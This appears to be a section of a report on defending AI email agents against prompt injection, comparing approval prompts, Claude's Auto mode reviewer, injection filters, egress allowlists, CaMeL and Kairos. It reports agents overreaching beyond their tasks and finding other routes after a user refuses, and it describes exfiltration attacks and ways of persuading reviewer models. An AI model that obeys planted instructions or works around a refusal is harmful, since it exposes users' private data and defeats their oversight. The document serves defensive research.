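Writing permission rules in advance doesn't help if a tired user still has to make the decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* found that, under participants' own rules, agents took 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which participants had approved when asked. Only 26 of the 140 rules settled a decision beforehand. A rule of "never" for private data would have blocked every overreaching action in that category and none that the tasks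 required, so a few such rules might have protected people better than more requests for approval.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. That kind of supervision can work only while someone is watching, so it doesn't suit an agent that runs unattended overnight.

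Even an attentive reader would miss some errors, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out. The manager might see an email to Harlow containing new bank details but not that they came from a stranger's message. The action that runs can also differ from the one the user approved, as when the postmark-mcp connector added a hidden recipient after approval.

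Refusing a prompt may not stop the agent either, because agents normally look for another way to finish the job. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this can feel like overreach to a user who objected to the purpose of the action. If the manager refuses an email to Harlow, the agent might post the same text on Harlow's ticket.

### Claude's Auto mode

According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the only alternative to frequent prompts in commercial agents is often a model that reviews actions, and users may have little control over it. Claude's Auto mode uses a reviewer of this kind. Claude asks before each action in Manual mode, while in Auto mode an automated check replaces the prompt. Anthropic's browser extension also has a Skip mode, with neither prompts nor a check.

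Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and Team subscribers in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Auto mode covers sending from Gmail, so users who have never changed a setting may no longer see a prompt before Claude sends mail, unless their organisation requires one. Anthropic tells users who want to approve each email to choose Manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

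#### How the check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process for the coding agent:

1. A scanner examines what Claude's tools bring back, such as a web page. If the text seems to be trying to redirect Claude, the scanner adds a warning.
2. Claude proposes an action. Reading a file, and other actions on a list of safe ones, go ahead without a check.
3. For anything else, a separate model looks at the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders more slowly if it would block the action.
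4. If the model blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The separate model isn't given Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read, so neither can lead it to approve an action. But this also prevents it from checking where a detail came from. If the manager asks for a refund to Harlow and Claude drafts an email with an account number, the model can't determine whether the number came from the firm's records or a hostile message. If the Gmail check works the same way, it also couldn't detect that a sentence about a driver's hospital stay came from a private chat.

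#### How often it misses

The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions that had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. Vague requests such as "deal with it" make this mistake more likely.

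Later versions did better. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. In another evaluation, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. That last result is largely due to the models themselves, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded even with the check and the prompts both off.

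Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these tests, and all of them used its coding agent, though the 720 injection attempts reached the agent through a browser and included attempts at financial fraud. The tests are good evidence that the check is safer than a bored person clicking "Allow", but Anthropic says it is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. Mistakes in email may also do more harm than the average mistake in code, because developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

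### Filters that look for injected text

A filter scans incoming text for instructions aimed at the agent. Most filters label each text "attack" or "harmless", but an email attack has to get through several stages to do damage. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) studied these stages in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, using about 460,000 entries from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant. To succeed, an email had to be retrieved by the assistant, get past the contest's defences, and make the assistant call its sending tool with the address and content the attacker wanted. Only 0.72% of entries succeeded.

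Hashmi and colleagues trained models to predict whether an email that had reached one stage would pass the next. They tested the models on a random sample of entries, then on entries from a later phase of the contest, which is closer to how a filter meets new attacks. The scores run from 0 to 1 and fall if a model either misses cases or raises false alarms:

| Prediction | Random sample | Later phase |
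|---|---|---|
| The retrieved email gets past the defences | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| It then makes the assistant call the sending tool | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| The call uses the attacker's address | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| The call carries the content the attacker wanted | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Hashmi and colleagues conclude that the later stages are easier to predict, and recommend checking the details of a tool call as well as the incoming text. The recommendation is sensible, but the scores in the table make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. Most of the calls probably used the attacker's address, so a model that always predicted this would also have scored well. On a separate measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the last two predictions scored only 0.63 and 0.67 in the later phase.

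Filters can also flag ordinary mail, because customers write things like "please ignore my last invoice". One of the filters flagged 65.2% of a set of harmless texts chosen for containing suspicious words. After training on similar harmless texts, it flagged 0.6%. The researchers' complete system compares the user's request with what the retrieved email asks for. It beat five existing filters on average, but its strict setting, which raises few false alarms, caught only 2.3% of attacks in a collection from NVIDIA. A looser version caught all of them but flagged 27.7% of the harmless texts.

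Attackers who adapt to a filter have beaten many published filters, according to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025).

#### AgentDojo's chat and office tasks

Hempel and colleagues compared a filter with two cheaper methods that only change the text the agent reads. The percentages are for GPT-4.1. The attack columns cover AgentDojo's Slack tasks and its Workspace tasks, which involve email, calendars and files:

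| Defence | Slack attacks that succeeded | Workspace attacks that succeeded | All AgentDojo tasks completed with no attack present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 35.0% | 82.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after the outside text | 74.3% | 30.0% | 87.6% |
| Mark outside text as data | 81.9% | 41.2% | 81.7% |
| Filter trained to spot injected text | 16.2% | 18.3% | 40.1% |

The filter stopped most of the attacks, but with it on, the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks, so an office would probably soon turn it off.

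Even without a filter, newer models resist these attacks much better than older ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents divide the work. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, compared with 36.1% against GPT-4.1. In *GRAD* (2026), an undefended agent running on DeepSeek Flash obeyed one of 20 attacks in the Slack tasks and none of 20 in the Workspace tasks.

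AgentDojo dates from 2024 and its standard attacks don't adapt, so these rates are probably too optimistic if the attacker is determined. *Bounded Agents* cites a contest with 272,000 attacks in which each of 13 leading models sometimes obeyed the attacker, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. If each hostile email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, an attacker who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

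An agent that resists an attack may still fail to do its work. In *aiAuthZ*'s banking test, Claude Fable 5 obeyed none of the 20 attacks, but it also completed none of the user's tasks while under attack. A stranger who can't steal anything from the accounts manager's agent may still be able to stop it from answering customers.

### Controls on outgoing network traffic

Network controls act when the agent's computer or server tries to contact a website, after the model has chosen an action. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compares network controls with defences in the agent's instructions. The researchers gave a small open model a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction. In 423 of 480 runs, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user looked normal, so a filter that checked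 only the answer would have missed them.

The researchers then tried each defence 30 times against one version of the attack:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 30 of 30 |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 20 of 30 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 of 30 |
| The instruction and the tags together | 17 of 30 |
| A list of approved domains | 0 of 30 |
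| A block on suspicious-looking addresses | 0 of 30 |

With the list of approved domains in place, the agent still tried to reach the attacker's server in every run, but the network blocked every attempt. The list would work equally well with a better or worse model. The block on suspicious addresses is weaker than its score suggests, because it looked for unusual domain endings and telltale words, which an attacker could easily avoid.

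Lan and colleagues also tested two checks on the contents of each request, and no data got out with either. Those results are harder to interpret because the agent tried to contact the attacker in only 23% of runs with one check and never with the other, and a check on the network shouldn't change what the agent attempts.

The experiment favoured the attacker because the model was small, had few instructions and could see the key directly. A stronger model would probably have followed the attacker's instructions less often, which would change the results in the first four rows much more than the result for the approved list.

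A list of approved sites fails if one of those sites will pass data on. EchoLeak sent data out through a Microsoft Teams service and SearchLeak through Bing, both of which Microsoft's own page allowed. The list also doesn't stop data from leaving by email, because the agent is supposed to contact the mail service. For the accounts manager, a network control therefore needs to be combined with a list of approved recipients.

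The user loses open web browsing, and someone has to maintain the list of approved sites. If Harlow sends a link to a delivery report on a courier's site, the agent can't open it until an administrator adds that site. ChatGPT lets organisations restrict outside calls to approved domains for some connected apps, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. Rovo's web search setting failed, so a firm has good reason to test such a control before relying on it.

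### Separating the reader from the sender

All of these limits leave one model reading strangers' text and choosing what to do next. A firm can instead divide the work so that the part that reads hostile text has no tools, and the part with tools never reads the text. In 2023 Willison proposed a version with two models, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. The workshop equipment firm could use a simple form of it to acknowledge billing complaints:

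1. The manager picks Harlow's address from the customer records. Nothing in an email can change it.
2. A model with no tools reads Harlow's email and fills in two fields, the invoice number and the disputed amount.
3. Ordinary code checks that the firm issued that invoice to Harlow and that the amount is a number no larger than the total.
4. Another program, which never sees the email, puts the two values into a standard message and sends it to the address from step 1.

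If the email contains a planted instruction, the reading model may follow it, but it can still return only an invoice number and an amount. It can't add a recipient, attach a price list or search the mailbox. The message has no space for the driver's hospital stay, so the firm avoids disclosing it without relying on a model to judge what is private.

The protection depends on restricting what each field can hold. Jacob and colleagues let the reading model pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can carry an instruction. If the firm added a free-text field called "reason for complaint" and let the sending model read it, an attacker could use it to pass that model an instruction.

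#### False data in the permitted fields

An attacker can still get false values into the fields. If the second delivery charge was £40, a planted instruction could make the reading model return £400, and the firm would acknowledge a £400 dispute in its own name. The check in step 3 would catch this only if £400 exceeded the invoice total. Establishing whether the second delivery took place requires a warehouse record or a person, because no format check can do it.

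Jacob and colleagues don't claim that their method protects against false data. In their online shopping agent, one model reads each product review and converts it into scores from 0 to 10 for relevance and support. A dishonest review can't give the agent an instruction to buy something, but it can still receive a score of 10.

The separation also makes the agent less helpful. If Harlow asks in the same email to move Thursday's delivery, the standard message doesn't cover the request because it has no field for it. Someone has to design each such task in advance.

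#### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, which removes much of that design work by having a model write the plan. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, without tools, extracts details from outside text when the program needs them, and the planning model never receives those details.

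*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the program also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Suppose the plan is to find Harlow's invoice and email a summary to the address in the thread. An injected instruction can't add a step, but it could make the second model return the attacker's address. Before the email goes out, CaMeL checks the labels and can refuse to send private data to an address that came from an untrusted message.

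Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. When Hempel and colleagues tested CaMeL with GPT-4.1, it let through 0.2% of attacks but completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. They enforced its security rules and had no user to approve blocked actions, which may explain part of the difference in task completion.

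*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) shows that CaMeL's labels can mark a value as trusted even though untrusted text determined it. For example, a plan might set the refund to £40 if Harlow's email says the goods never arrived, and to zero otherwise. Both amounts come from the trusted plan, but the email determines which one the firm pays.

#### Agents that pass work to each other

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked one agent for data about job applicants and another to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. CaMeL protected each agent separately. The coordinating agent put the summary, including an attacker's planted instruction, into its request to the sending agent. The sending agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the data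 to an outside address.

The proposed defense, multi-CaMeL, passes the instruction and the data through separate channels. Across five models, the average share of successful attacks fell from 12.9% with no protection to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The agents completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models. A company might need this defense if its agents can recruit one another, as ServiceNow's did in AppOmni's attack. Multi-CaMeL covers only arrangements in which each agent takes orders from a single other agent, so it doesn't cover a group of agents talking freely in a channel.

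#### Tasks that don't fit a plan

A plan written in advance can't include a step that becomes necessary only after the agent has read something. This caused most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw on ordinary tasks. CaMeL handles "Send Harlow a copy of invoice 2041" well, but not "Read Harlow's email and do whatever it takes to sort it out", because the next step then depends on the email's contents, which CaMeL prevents.

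Hempel and colleagues designed Kairos partly for open-ended work. It checks the agent's actions from outside, without changing the agent itself. If the important details of an action, such as a recipient, come from a source the firm trusts, Kairos allows the action. Otherwise it holds the action and, where it can, lets the agent continue with a stand-in result. A separate model then compares the held action with the user's request and either releases or cancels the action.

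| Defence | Slack attacks that succeeded | Workspace attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | Open-ended AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 35.0% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| Progent | 7.6% | 10.8% | 78.2% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% | Not tested |
| Kairos | 2.9% | 0.0% | 85.1% | 51.7% |

The completion figures are for tasks with no attack present. When AgentDyn's material contained attacks, Kairos completed 37.1% of the tasks, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent. Kairos did worse because later steps often needed a result that it was withholding. When Hempel and colleagues removed the separate model and had the system refuse every doubtful action, AgentDojo completion halved to 42.7%.

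Kairos offers a weaker guarantee than a fixed plan because its separate model reads untrusted text, and an attacker can try to persuade that model. When an attacker rewrote its messages over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks were on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. A manager who tells an agent to do what Harlow's email asks gives the same kind of permission.

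#### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, offers a simpler test for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities in one session:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
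- It can change things or communicate with outsiders.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's last item also covers harm other than theft, such as deleting mail. The two-part design for Harlow satisfies the rule because the part that reads the email can't send anything, and a separate part that never reads the email does the sending. Willison objected that two abilities can still be dangerous, since an agent that reads strangers' messages and can change things might do damage even without access to private data.

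An assistant that reads the manager's inbox and answers customers has all three abilities. Meta says such an agent should work only with a person's approval or another reliable check. With an ordinary approval prompt, the firm would rely on the manager to notice one bad reply among a day's worth of good ones.
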